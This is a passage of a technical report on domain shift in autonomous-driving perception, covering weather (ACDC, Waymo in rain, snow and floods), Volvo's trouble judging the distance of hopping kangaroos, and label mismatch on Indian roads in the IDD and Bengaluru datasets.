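Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, recorded Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and drove each route again on a clear day. They used GPS to pair each bad-weather or night image with a clear-day photograph of nearly the same view. Annotators then labelled the pixels of 4,006 bad-weather and night images with 19 classes, such as road, pavement and car. The clear photographs helped them label what the weather had hidden, including road under snow. The training and test images come from different places.

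The score is the IoU of the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, in percent. The table compares HRNet trained on Cityscapes with HRNet trained on all four ACDC conditions. The last column is the 80.4 that HRNet reached on Cityscapes minus the score of the ACDC-trained network.

| Test condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Transfer loss | Difficulty of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
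| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 36.3 | 5.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 44.7 | 15.1 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 41.2 | 4.1 |
| All | 35.3 | 75.0 | 39.7 | 5.4 |

Driving perception models' scores drop most at night, which is also the hardest condition to adapt them to. In rain, fog and snow, a network with suitable training came within six points of its clear-weather score.

HRNet is an extreme case, since the overall transfer loss for three other networks ranged from 17 to 28 points. HRNet scored highest of the four when trained on ACDC, but second-lowest of the five Cityscapes-trained networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested. They suggest it had overfitted to Cityscapes. When trained on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather data did not lower its clear-weather score.

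Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location isn't a cause, because both datasets come from central Europe. That seems mostly right, but the camera changed too. They used a GoPro, mounted outside the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Another of their experiments suggests that weather doesn't explain the whole loss. They trained DeepLabv3+, a different network, on one condition at a time and tested it on all four.

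| DeepLabv3+ trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear, day) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The network trained only on night images scored 12.8 points higher in daytime fog than the one trained on clear days. Appearance alone makes this hard to explain, since a foggy day hardly looks more like night than like a clear day. Part of the advantage may come from the camera and country that ACDC's fog and night images share. Training on difficult images may also make a network more robust in general. A network trained on the clear photographs of the same routes would help separate these explanations, but in 2021 only the bad-weather and night images had labels.

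Newer networks lose less accuracy when moved to ACDC. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a network that scored 81.86 on Cityscapes and 61.85 on ACDC with no ACDC training, a drop of 20 points compared with HRNet's 45. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have scored different parts of ACDC. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes an efficient network that scored 75.07 after training on ACDC's labels, almost the same as HRNet's score in 2021. Night was still its hardest condition.

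### A new city in the rain

Waymo's recordings from Kirkland, a city near Seattle, differ from its main dataset in both place and weather. About 98% of the Kirkland lidar frames are rainy, against less than 1% in the main dataset, which comes from California and Arizona. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, trained the lidar detector PointPillars on the main dataset and tested it on both. They also picked out the few dry frames from Kirkland, which partly separates the effect of the city from that of the rain.

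| Test recordings | Missing lidar points per frame | Points per vehicle | Vehicle AP, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Arizona, mostly dry | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

Moving to dry Kirkland lowered the score by half a point, and rain lowered it by another 21. Vehicles were about the same size in both places, so the error that ruined moves between Germany and America did not arise. But by the dataset's own counts, Kirkland has only about 400 dry frames, as many as two 20-second recordings contain, so a couple of easy streets could hide a real difference between the cities.

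Rain lowered scores proportionally more at long range. Within 30 metres, PointPillars scored 84.4 on the main dataset and 63.1 in Kirkland. Beyond 50 metres, it scored 28.2 and 7.7. A distant car returns few points even in dry weather, so losing some of them matters more.

Pedestrian scores fell even further, from 55.2 to 20.7. Xu and colleagues have no dry Kirkland score for pedestrians, so the cause could be rain, different streets, or hoods and umbrellas that change how people look.

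The study tested no detector trained on rainy Kirkland, so it can't show how much of the 21 points is transfer loss.

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy, semantic point generation, which tries to fill in the missing parts of objects. During training, it hides a quarter of the small cells of space that contain lidar points, and a network learns to predict what was in them. In use, the network adds as many as 8,000 artificial points where it expects an object, and the detector works on the real and artificial points together. This raised the vehicle score in Kirkland from 34.7 to 41.6, but it also raised the score on the main dataset from 57.3 to 62.4, so the gap shrank only from 22.6 to 20.9 points. Most of the gain came from improving the detector in all weather, with little specific to rain.

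### Heavier snow, higher scores

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors, trained on clear-weather recordings from KITTI, on scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula in which snowflakes caused up to 28% of the points. When they sorted the scans by the amount of falling snow, all five detectors scored higher in the heavier snow. The same happened on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset recorded with a different lidar, after they had fine-tuned the detectors on half of it.

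Falling snow makes detection harder. When Yang and Bos filtered out the snowflakes, scores in Michigan rose by 6.72% on average, but they were still higher in scans with heavier snowfall. The cars in the snowiest scans had more lidar points on them, and the number of points on a car and its distance best predicted whether the detectors found it. The amount of falling snow had almost no influence on the prediction.

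Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and reflects the laser in all directions, whereas bare paint reflects more of it away from the sensor. This is plausible but untested. The light and heavy snow fell on different scenes, so the cars in the snowiest scenes may have been easier to detect for other reasons. Scanning the same parked cars before and after a snowfall would test the explanation directly.

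The result also casts doubt on comparisons with the opposite finding. Yang and Bos cite an earlier evaluation in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. That evaluation pooled four datasets with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may have caused some of the drop.

### What more data can fix

Weather can make a model fail because the sensor never received the information, because the training data had no scenes that looked like that, or because people behave differently in such weather. Each cause needs a different remedy.

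More training data is the best remedy for unfamiliar appearance. Training on ACDC's 1,600 labelled images raised HRNet's score from 35.3 to 75.0. Just 100 labelled images raised the score of DeepLabv2, an older network, from 38.0 to 47.1. Sakaridis and colleagues also tried eight methods of adapting DeepLabv2 with unlabelled images. Six lowered its score, and the best reached 45.7. Unlabelled data has since become more useful, raising the score of *FRIEREN*'s network from 61.85 to 66.08.

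ACDC also gives a rough measure of how much information is missing from images in each condition. Its annotators first labelled each image without help, then corrected the labels using the clear photograph and the video. The pixels whose labels changed are those that a person could not read reliably from the image alone. Sakaridis and colleagues recalculated DeepLabv3+'s scores as if the model had flagged exactly these pixels as uncertain, and counted each flag as correct. The score rose by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but only 1.5 in rain and in snow. By this measure, night images are missing the most information, which is consistent with night remaining difficult even after training.

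If a pedestrian leaves no trace in a camera's images, more images from the same camera can't reveal that pedestrian. Training can at best teach a model to guess from the surroundings and report its uncertainty. Adding radar may help because it can capture information the camera misses. Heating or cleaning a sensor may also reduce how much information is lost. Otherwise the car has to drive more slowly or stay parked.

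Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h and needs half a second to react. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it stops within about 31 metres. On snow, where it might brake only half as hard, it needs 55 metres. If fog limits reliable detection to 50 metres, 50 km/h is acceptable on the wet road but too fast on the snow. At 30 km/h, the car would stop on snow within 22 metres. Better detection of snow-covered cars doesn't change this calculation unless it also extends the detection range.

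Changed behaviour is the hardest of the three to study. Drivers follow the tyre tracks in the snow even where these cross the hidden lane lines, and pedestrians walk in the road when snow blocks the pavement. A planner that takes lane positions from a stored map may then misjudge where vehicles and pedestrians will go, even if those positions are correct. Local recordings can help, but engineers have to collect them in winter, and cities clear snow differently. ACDC and the Kirkland study evaluate perception in recorded scenes, so neither can measure how much accuracy a planner loses this way.

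### How far simulated weather predicts the real thing

Engineers can't control when a blizzard happens, so they often add simulated weather to recordings made in clear conditions. A typical fog simulation weakens each lidar echo with a formula like the one above and adds false echoes near the sensor. Snow simulations place flakes at random in the path of each beam. Camera simulations reduce contrast more at greater distances.

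There is no standard way to simulate fog for lidar, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), and one simple model is meant to reproduce measurements from a fog chamber only 30 metres long. Yang and Bos point out that snow simulations mostly leave out the snow that settles on cars and roads. They cite simulations in which detection steadily worsens as snowfall increases, but they found the opposite on real roads, so a company that relied on such a simulation could predict the wrong trend.

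In the ACDC tests, a network trained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog scored 45.6 in real fog, no better than the best network trained on clear images, which scored 46.4. A method that combined artificial fog with real foggy images from Zurich reached 51.2. Four networks that were trained on 400 labelled images of real fog scored between 52.2 and 70.8.

Simulating rain during training did little better in Kirkland. Xu and colleagues removed 17% of the lidar points at random, to match the share that rain removes, but the detector's vehicle score rose by only 0.8 points. Real rain removes points in irregular patches, so removing the same share at random did not prepare the detector well for it.

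*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained the lidar detector PV-RCNN on different sets of 4,000 scans and tested it on real snow scans from CADC. The detector did very poorly when trained only on clear-weather scans. Replacing half of them with real CADC scans improved it greatly, and real scans helped more than simulated ones. But the CADC training scans also shared the test scans' lidar and Canadian streets, so the comparison overstates how much the detector learned from the snow itself.

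Simulation seems more useful as an addition to real data. *LiDSeg* trained its network first on pairs of clear and artificially degraded images, then on ACDC's real ones. *WILD SAM* (2026) mixes simulated rain and snow with unlabelled real recordings and reports consistent gains on real bad weather. *S2R-Bench* (2025) pairs real and simulated versions of snow, fog and strong sunlight, so it can be used to check simulators directly. If a simulator is good, detectors should rank in the same order and lose similar amounts of accuracy on both versions.

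### Waymo's winters

Waymo built its service in warm places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles and is now expanding into cold ones. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes years of test drives in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, with tens of thousands of miles in snow. The cars heat and clean their sensors automatically. According to the company, the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking force when it detects less grip. Each car also shares its weather measurements with the others in its city.

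Waymo says it tests these functions on public roads, on closed courses with ice, and in simulation, where it has recreated a rare snowfall in New Orleans. Its account includes no detection scores, crash rates or counts of human interventions in snow, so outsiders can't check how well the functions work.

Waymo is also changing its sensors. Its sixth-generation system, introduced in the new Ojai taxi, has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). The older Jaguar taxis have 29 cameras. A Waymo vice-president said that the new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors and that the lidars reach further and give a clearer picture, according to World Journal's *Waymo第6代Driver系統 可應付惡劣天候*. These changes may well help in snow, but Waymo is making them at about the same time as it moves into new climates,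 so recordings from the older cars match those from the new cars less closely.

In the winter of 2025–26, Waymo filmed its cars on slushy streets in six places, including New York, Detroit and Philadelphia. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the work the company described afterwards included charging batteries in the cold, learning how each city clears and closes its roads, and finding places to stop where a snowbank doesn't block the passenger's door. Much of that work had little to do with detecting objects.

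Denver, the next cold city on Waymo's list, had a warm, dry winter. Waymo told a local station that this didn't matter because every car benefits from what others learn in snowier cities (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). In effect, Waymo is claiming that what its cars learn from snow in Minneapolis or Detroit transfers to snow in Denver. The ACDC results suggest that much of what a model learns about snow's appearance should carry over, but they don't cover Denver's drivers or snow clearance. Waymo published no test of the claim.

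Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Detroit may offer a comparison of sensors this winter, since Tesla is bringing its camera-only cars there too, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). But the two companies' cars differ in nearly everything else, so a better record for one would not show that its sensors were the reason.

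The best-documented weather failures so far involve water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, including some with the sixth-generation system (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). In May, it paused service in six cities during storms in the American South. It had issued a software update by then, but another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

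Flooded roads are hard for cameras, lidar and radar because these sensors register the surface of the water and not its depth. Training on pictures of flooded streets would help if the cars failed to detect water, but if they detected it and misjudged its depth, they would need other information, such as flood warnings or maps of low-lying roads. Waymo's response suggests the second problem, since the company says it monitors forecasts and alerts, keeps cars away from areas where flash floods could occur, and may suspend service in intense rain.

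On 18 November 2026, a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Several Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic. The mayor counted at least five, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), and remote operators needed half an hour to move one with a passenger inside. Stopping is safer than driving into a creek, but a stopped car can block ambulances and fire engines. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm.

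San Francisco is one of Waymo's oldest cities and supplied much of its public dataset, so moving to a new city can't explain why the cars stopped there. The storm was also so extreme that any driver would probably have had much of the same difficulty. Infobae reports that 59 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre that day, close to the average of 66 for the whole of November.

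## Kangaroos in Australia: a distance estimate that assumed feet on the ground

In June 2017, Volvo's technical manager in Australia reportedly told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that hopping kangaroos confused the company's animal detection system. Volvo had developed the system in Sweden around moose and other large animals, and it overestimated the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop. The most likely cause is that the system used the point where an animal's feet met the road to estimate its distance. If so, the fault lay at least partly in the assumption that the feet were on the ground, and more pictures of kangaroos might not have fixed it. Volvo published no error rates, so the case doesn't show how often the system failed.

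### A system built around moose

Volvo's animal detection is a driver-assistance function that warns the driver and then brakes. Volvo Cars' *Animal Detection* describes an early version that used a radar and an infrared camera. Engineers developed it using film of moose, red deer, fallow deer and horses. According to GoAuto (2013), the camera could detect animals up to 30 metres away, and Volvo designed the function for speeds of 100 to 110 km/h. If a collision was unavoidable, the function would slow the car to below 80 km/h. A car at 100 km/h covers 30 metres in 1.1 seconds, so at that range the function could make a crash less severe but couldn't stop the car in time.

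Volvo didn't expect the first version to work on kangaroos. According to CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, Volvo's senior safety engineer, Martin Magnusson, said this version focused on larger animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries. The company planned to test later versions in Australia.

In 2015, a Volvo team went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos by the roadside. Volvo said at the time that Australia had more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year, costing over 75 million Australian dollars in insurance claims. Magnusson described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic than the animals Volvo had studied in Sweden. Volvo's technology used a radar in the grille to find moving objects and a light-sensitive camera in the windscreen to determine their direction. After 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos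 on the road, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017).

### What Volvo said and what reporters added

In the best-known statement, David Pickett, the technical manager, told the ABC that when a kangaroo is in the air, "it actually looks like it's further away", and that it looks closer when it lands. Matthews (2017) gives a longer version of the quotation, in which he adds that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves.

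The explanation that usually accompanies Pickett's statement may not be his. Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, Matthews and ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* all report in their own words that the system used the ground or road surface as a reference point. Carlist.my's *Kangaroos Confuse Volvo’s Animal Detection Software* quotes Pickett as saying almost the same thing, but the quotation marks are probably a mistake. Gilboy, in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos*, goes further and describes a two-dimensional model that gauges distance from where an animal seems to stand, which is a reasonable interpretation but not a Volvo statement. A later retelling, Allianz's *The future is autonomous* (2021), instead attributes the problem to the animals' sudden changes of direction.

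The reports also leave it unclear whether a finished function failed. SiliconANGLE (2017) calls the function the "Large Animal Detection system", and according to Matthews, Volvo's 2017 S90 and XC90 models already used it. But ITS International says Volvo's researchers were still working on the kangaroo problem, which fits Magnusson's earlier warning about the first version. Many headlines may therefore have presented unfinished work on kangaroos as the failure of a finished product.

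The headlines also called the cars self-driving, and Just Auto describes the test vehicles as autonomous prototypes. But Volvo describes the system as a driver-assistance function, which left the driver responsible.

### The geometry of a hop

If the road is flat and the camera's height is known, software can calculate an object's distance in a single image from the point where the object touches the ground. The further away that point is, the closer it appears to the horizon. For a camera at height h and an animal standing at distance d, the angle α between the horizon and the animal's feet satisfies

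tan α = h / d

The software measures the angle and solves for d. When the animal jumps and its feet rise to height z, the angle shrinks to

tan α = (h − z) / d

If the software still assumes that the feet are on the ground, it calculates

estimated distance = h / tan α = d × h / (h − z)

Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the kangaroo is 30 metres away with its feet 0.5 metres up. The estimate is 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 metres. When the kangaroo lands at the same distance, the estimate returns to 30 metres. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Volvo's system, but the error is in the direction Pickett described.

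The percentage error depends on the heights of the feet and the camera, not on the distance. The table gives the estimates for a kangaroo 30 metres away.

| Height of feet | Camera at 1.4 m, as in a car | Camera at 2.5 m, as in a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 0.2 m | 35 m | 33 m |
| 0.5 m | 47 m | 38 m |
| 0.8 m | 70 m | 44 m |

The error becomes more serious when the software uses changes in distance to estimate speed. Suppose a car approaches at 100 km/h while a kangaroo hops straight across the road, its feet rising half a metre in about a third of a second and falling in the same time. At take-off, the kangaroo is 39 metres away and the estimate is correct. At the top of the hop, it is 30 metres away but the estimate is 47. When it lands, it is 21 metres away and the estimate is correct again. The kangaroo therefore seems to move away from the car at nearly 90 km/h and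 then towards it at almost 290 km/h. An emergency braking system that divides distance by closing speed to predict the time of a collision would predict no collision while the kangaroo was rising.

Grass can cause the same error as hopping if the software estimates distance from an animal's lowest visible point. Half a metre of grass in front of a standing kangaroo would then have the same effect as half a metre of air below a hopping one. A moose in deep roadside snow could seem farther away than it is for the same reason.

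The formula fits Pickett's description, but his remark about changing shapes would also fit a different error. Software can estimate distance from an object's apparent size, as in the earlier example of a changed camera lens. If it expects an upright kangaroo 1.5 metres tall, and the animal leans forward in mid-hop so that its body spans only 1 metre from top to bottom, the software will place a kangaroo 30 metres away at 45 metres.

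The story is harder to explain because the system also used radar, which measures distance directly and is barely affected by a hop. Perhaps the radar didn't detect kangaroos reliably, or the system braked only when the camera and radar detections matched. In the second case, a 17-metre difference between their distance estimates could have made the system treat one kangaroo as two unrelated objects. Volvo didn't publish enough about the system to settle this.

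### Why more kangaroo pictures might not help

A system that brakes for a kangaroo has to recognise it, measure its distance and predict where it will go. More pictures would help most with recognition, by teaching a detector what a kangaroo looks like when it sits, stands or hops. But if the system calculates distance with a fixed formula that assumes the kangaroo's feet are on the ground, even a perfect box around an airborne kangaroo gives 47 metres instead of 30. A detection score based on boxes in the image would not reveal this error.

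A neural network that estimates distance could also learn the ground-contact rule without anyone having designed it, because almost everything in ordinary driving data stands on the ground. In that case, recordings of hopping kangaroos could help, provided that they included measured distances. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a review of camera systems that warn of collisions, found that some estimate distance with neural networks and others with camera geometry.

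Wang and colleagues isolated the size error of German-trained car detectors by substituting the true car sizes. Engineers could use the same approach for kangaroos by keeping the camera's detections, replacing its distance estimates with ones from a reference lidar, and counting the failures that remained. Those failures would have some other cause, such as missed animals or bad predictions.

Even this test wouldn't measure the transfer loss, which requires a comparison with a comparable system developed in Australia. Kangaroos would be hard for that system too, because they move unpredictably and are most active around sunrise and sunset.

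### What other sensors would change

Lidar doesn't need the ground-contact assumption, so it gives the right distance whether or not the animal's feet touch the road. It can also register an obstacle that the software doesn't recognise as an animal. But a distant kangaroo returns few points, and the software may ignore a small cluster it can't identify. Volvo later fitted lidar to its electric EX90, but EV Powered's *Volvo drops LiDAR tech from all electric EX90 and ES90 for 2026* reports that the 2026 versions of both models don't have it. CarExpert's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* reports that Volvo maintains the removal doesn't make its cars less safe, but hasn't detailed how it affects specific functions.

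Radar also measures how fast an object approaches, so its readings would conflict with camera estimates that placed a kangaroo further and further away as it hopped upward. But radar's coarse resolution makes it hard to separate an animal from a nearby fence or guard rail.

Stereo vision compares images from two cameras a known distance apart. With focal length f in pixels, spacing B in metres and a shift of p pixels between the two images, the distance is

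d = f × B / p

This formula doesn't use the position of the animal's feet, but small errors in the measured shift between the two images matter more at long range. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an error of half a pixel changes the estimate by about 0.75 metres at 30 metres and by 3 metres at 60.

Tracking the animal over several frames helps only if the software accounts for hopping. Tracking software often smooths noisy measurements, which works well when they are too high about as often as too low, but the ground-contact error always makes the kangaroo look too far away. For a kangaroo that stays 30 metres from the camera and hops half a metre high, the distance estimate averages about 40 metres while the animal is airborne. A better method would rely on the moments of landing or estimate the height of the feet along with the distance.

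### Research on detecting animals from the road

Early research on animal detection from vehicles concentrated on moose and deer. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018), in *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, describe one infrared system whose developers tested it in nine simple scenarios, using an Icelandic horse with a rider in place of a moose. The horse stood still in most of them. A later system for large animals used only daytime side views of animals in full sight. Kangaroo collisions usually happen at dusk or at night, with the animal coming from either side of the road.

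Saleh and colleagues had too few real recordings to train a detector, so they made synthetic images. They recorded the movements of kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, applied them to a 3D model, and placed the model in four simulated road scenes. This produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. They used 12,000 for training and 5,000 from different scenes for testing.

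Saleh and colleagues' detector, a Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. It reached an average precision of 92% on the synthetic test images. They also report that it worked on real depth images without further training. A stereo camera or lidar supplies the distances, so the detector doesn't have to infer them from the kangaroo's feet.

The 92% doesn't predict performance on a highway. The same simulator produced the training and test images, and its virtual cameras turned to follow the kangaroos at distances of 10 to 50 metres. A car's cameras point where the car is going, and an animal may come out from behind a tree. The maximum distance of 50 metres is also short for highway driving, since a car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop, not counting reaction time.

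Rare animals are even harder to collect data on. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Endangered Alert*, built a roadside detector for the cassowary, a large flightless bird, and tested it for five months in Far North Queensland. In an average week, they recorded over 60,000 vehicles but only 17 cassowaries. A detector that misclassified one vehicle in a thousand as a cassowary would produce about 60 false alarms a week, more than three for every real bird.

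The researchers trained the first version on pictures of the site into which they had pasted cassowaries cut from web images. The detector then collected images in the field, and a larger model on a server labelled them for further training. Because the larger model often missed cassowaries, the researchers also had it search for related names, such as "flightless bird". On a public set of ordinary photographs, this method improved detection for 17 of 19 types of object but worsened it for sheep and cows, partly because related names such as "llama" and "ibex" caused confusion.

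The cassowary detector warned drivers through an electronic sign when it detected a bird. Repeated training made it more accurate and more confident in the field. But its cameras were fixed by the road, where the background hardly changes, so the result doesn't show that a detector in a moving car would work equally well.

Fixed sensors can also detect kangaroos. They did so three times in a rail corridor during a 2026 trial by the New South Wales transport agency, according to iTnews' *TfNSW's 'Project Guardian' senses rail corridor, highway incursions*. That count excludes any animals the sensors missed. *Spot-the-Camel* (2023) provides a public set of labelled camel images intended to make roads safer.

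### Cars now on Australian roads

According to Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, the function still needs a direct side view of a large animal that is moving normally for its species. The manual warns about animals that are running, partly hidden, or viewed from the front or back, and about smaller animals such as cats and dogs. These warnings contradict the claim in Mobile World Live's *Kangaroo hop confounds assisted-driving tech* that Volvo's system had no problem with running animals or household pets. They also mean that the function might miss a galloping moose, so the weakness goes beyond animals that Volvo hadn't studied.

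The function isn't available in every country, according to ManualsLib's *Large animals*, a copy of the XC90 manual. In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced an alert that lets one car warn others about a large animal near the road. The company said the alert would be available in Europe, the United States and Canada, but didn't list Australia.

Tesla has offered its supervised Full Self-Driving system in Australia since September 2025. ClubAlfa's *Tesla FSD, Australia’s best-selling car now wants to drive itself* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update was meant to improve how the system interprets small animals, but gives no test results. Tesla also claims 40% fewer collisions with the system on than off. Tesla Mag's *160 millions de km en FSD et 40 % de collisions en moins* (2026) notes that the company didn't explain how it counted collisions, so the figure can't show how well the cars handle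 kangaroos.

Researchers in Queensland tested the system independently, driving a Tesla Model Y with it every day for more than 100 days. Zheng (2026), in *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, reports over 500 safety-critical events and human intervention on every trip. The recurring problems he describes include school-zone speed limits, railway crossings, complex roundabouts and e-scooter riders whom the system mistook for pedestrians. Animals aren't among them, but without a count of how many the car met, this doesn't show that the system handles them well.

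CarExpert reports that ANCAP, the Australian rating body, planned to apply the EX90's European five-star rating to the cars sold in Australia. A European rating doesn't show how a car responds to a hopping kangaroo.

Ordinary driving would take a long time to provide that evidence. Tesla says its system has been used for over 160 million kilometres of driving in Australia and New Zealand, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). Australians drive very roughly 250 billion kilometres a year, so 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year would be one every 12.5 million kilometres. At that rate, 160 million kilometres would produce about 13 strikes, and a drop to nine or ten could easily be chance. A test-track trial could measure the error in an afternoon, using a dummy kangaroo that hops and a lidar to record its true distance.

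## Indian traffic and foreign signs: when the list of labels no longer fits

A perception model can only assign categories it learned in training. The German Cityscapes dataset has categories for cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, but not for autorickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities. A model trained with those categories will either miss an autorickshaw or label it as something else. Even when a model names a road sign correctly, the sign can have a different legal meaning than it did in the country where the model was trained.

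The model's confidence may not reveal the mistake. Many classifiers compute a score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a model knows only three kinds of vehicle and gives an autorickshaw a score of 5 for car, 2 for motorcycle and 1 for truck. Then

p(car) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.94

The model assigns a probability of 94% to an answer that can't be right. If the scores were 1, −2 and −3, the evidence for every category would be much weaker, but the probability would still be 94% because only the differences between the scores matter. The probability compares the listed answers with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them fits.

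Many detectors have an extra "background" category or score each category separately, so they can reject every listed label. If they reject them all for an autorickshaw, it gets no box. With an animal-drawn cart, a detector could make both a labeling error and a detection error by labeling the driver as a pedestrian and missing the animal and the cart.

### The India Driving Dataset

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known test of this problem. The researchers recorded the India Driving Dataset in Bangalore, Hyderabad and the outskirts of both cities, on roads ranging from highways to single lanes. Annotators labelled every pixel of 10,004 images from 182 drives, about twice as many images as Cityscapes has.

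IDD uses 30 labels for training, compared with 19 in Cityscapes. The new ones include autorickshaw, animal, billboard and kerb. IDD also divides flat ground more finely, into road, ground that a car could drive on but not safely (such as a muddy verge), and ground where it can't drive. Models trained on Cityscapes often labelled such verges as road. "Fallback" labels cover objects that fit no other label, such as unusual vehicles.

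The annotators first practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with the existing labels more than 95% of the time. Differences in labelling rules should therefore matter less here than in the comparison of German and American car sizes.

Varma and colleagues trained the same network, DRN-D-38, on several datasets, including BDD100K, a collection of American dashboard-camera videos. They compared the trained versions on the 16 labels that all the datasets share. Scores are mean IoU in percent, and the last two columns are differences between scores.

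| Trained on | Tested on | Moved | Local | Transfer loss | Drop from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | IDD | 34 | 70 | 36 | 42 |
| IDD | Cityscapes | 49 | 76 | 27 | 21 |
| BDD100K | IDD | 32 | 70 | 38 | 28 |
| IDD | BDD100K | 44 | 60 | 16 | 26 |

A network trained on Indian streets (IDD) scored only slightly lower on them than a network trained on German streets (Cityscapes) scored on German ones. Most of the 42 points the Cityscapes network lost on IDD were therefore due to the change of dataset. On IDD, it scored 19 for buses, compared with 78 for the IDD network, and 30 for people, compared with 73. For vegetation, it trailed by only 14 points.

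The IDD network's performance fell less when it was moved to Germany, where it scored 74 for people, close to the local network's 81. IDD's more varied streets may make it better training data, but it also supplied more images, and the cameras differed. The local score of 70 in India may be somewhat high because Varma and colleagues divided the data by drive and not by area, so some test streets may also appear in the training data.

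The BDD100K result should be treated with more caution. The American network scored exactly zero in India for pavements, walls, fences, traffic signs and traffic lights. A network that recognises some of these in American images is unlikely to miss every pixel of all five in India, so the zeros may come from an error in matching the labels. Without those five classes, the transfer loss would be about 31 points instead of 38.

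These losses cover only the categories that the datasets share. The comparison has no separate scores for autorickshaws, animals or billboards, so any loss on those categories is in addition to the 36 points.

Adding the missing labels helps, but the model still has to learn to apply them correctly. Even when trained on IDD's labels, the network often confused billboards with buildings and traffic signs, and its IoU for the fallback vehicle label was below 25%. It did better with broader categories, scoring 85.9 with seven and 66.6 with 26. Some of that difference arises because merging categories removes errors, since calling a truck a bus is no longer wrong once both are labeled as vehicles. A broad label may still be enough for a planner to avoid hitting an unfamiliar vehicle, but it is less useful for predicting what the vehicle will do next, especially since autorickshaws move very differently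 from cars.

### More recent tests in Bengaluru

Newer Indian datasets use better detectors, though two of the largest come from traffic cameras rather than cars. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, tested detectors on 400 expert-labelled images from Bengaluru. A detector trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, scored 0.40 mAP on a scale of 0 to 1. Further training on Bengaluru images raised this to 0.67. Part of the gain must come from the viewpoint, because the cameras view traffic from above.

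These averages cover only cars, buses and trucks. The researchers excluded autorickshaws because COCO has no category for them, and motorcycles because COCO's boxes leave out the rider while the Bengaluru boxes include the rider. Two- and three-wheelers are among the three most common of the Bengaluru dataset's 14 vehicle types, so the comparison leaves out much of the traffic.

*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026), another dataset from the same group, allows a comparison using only images from fixed cameras. A detector trained on Chinese highway recordings scored 0.336 on cars, buses and vans in Bengaluru, while the same type of detector trained on Bengaluru images scored 0.838.

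Not all of this 50-point loss (on a 100-point scale) comes from moving between countries. A detector trained on TrafficCAM, a small set of Indian traffic-camera images, scored 0.474 in Bengaluru on a different group of shared classes, while the detector trained there scored 0.798. That is a loss of 32 points within India. Both detectors scored 0.49 on a random mixture of TrafficCAM and Bengaluru images.

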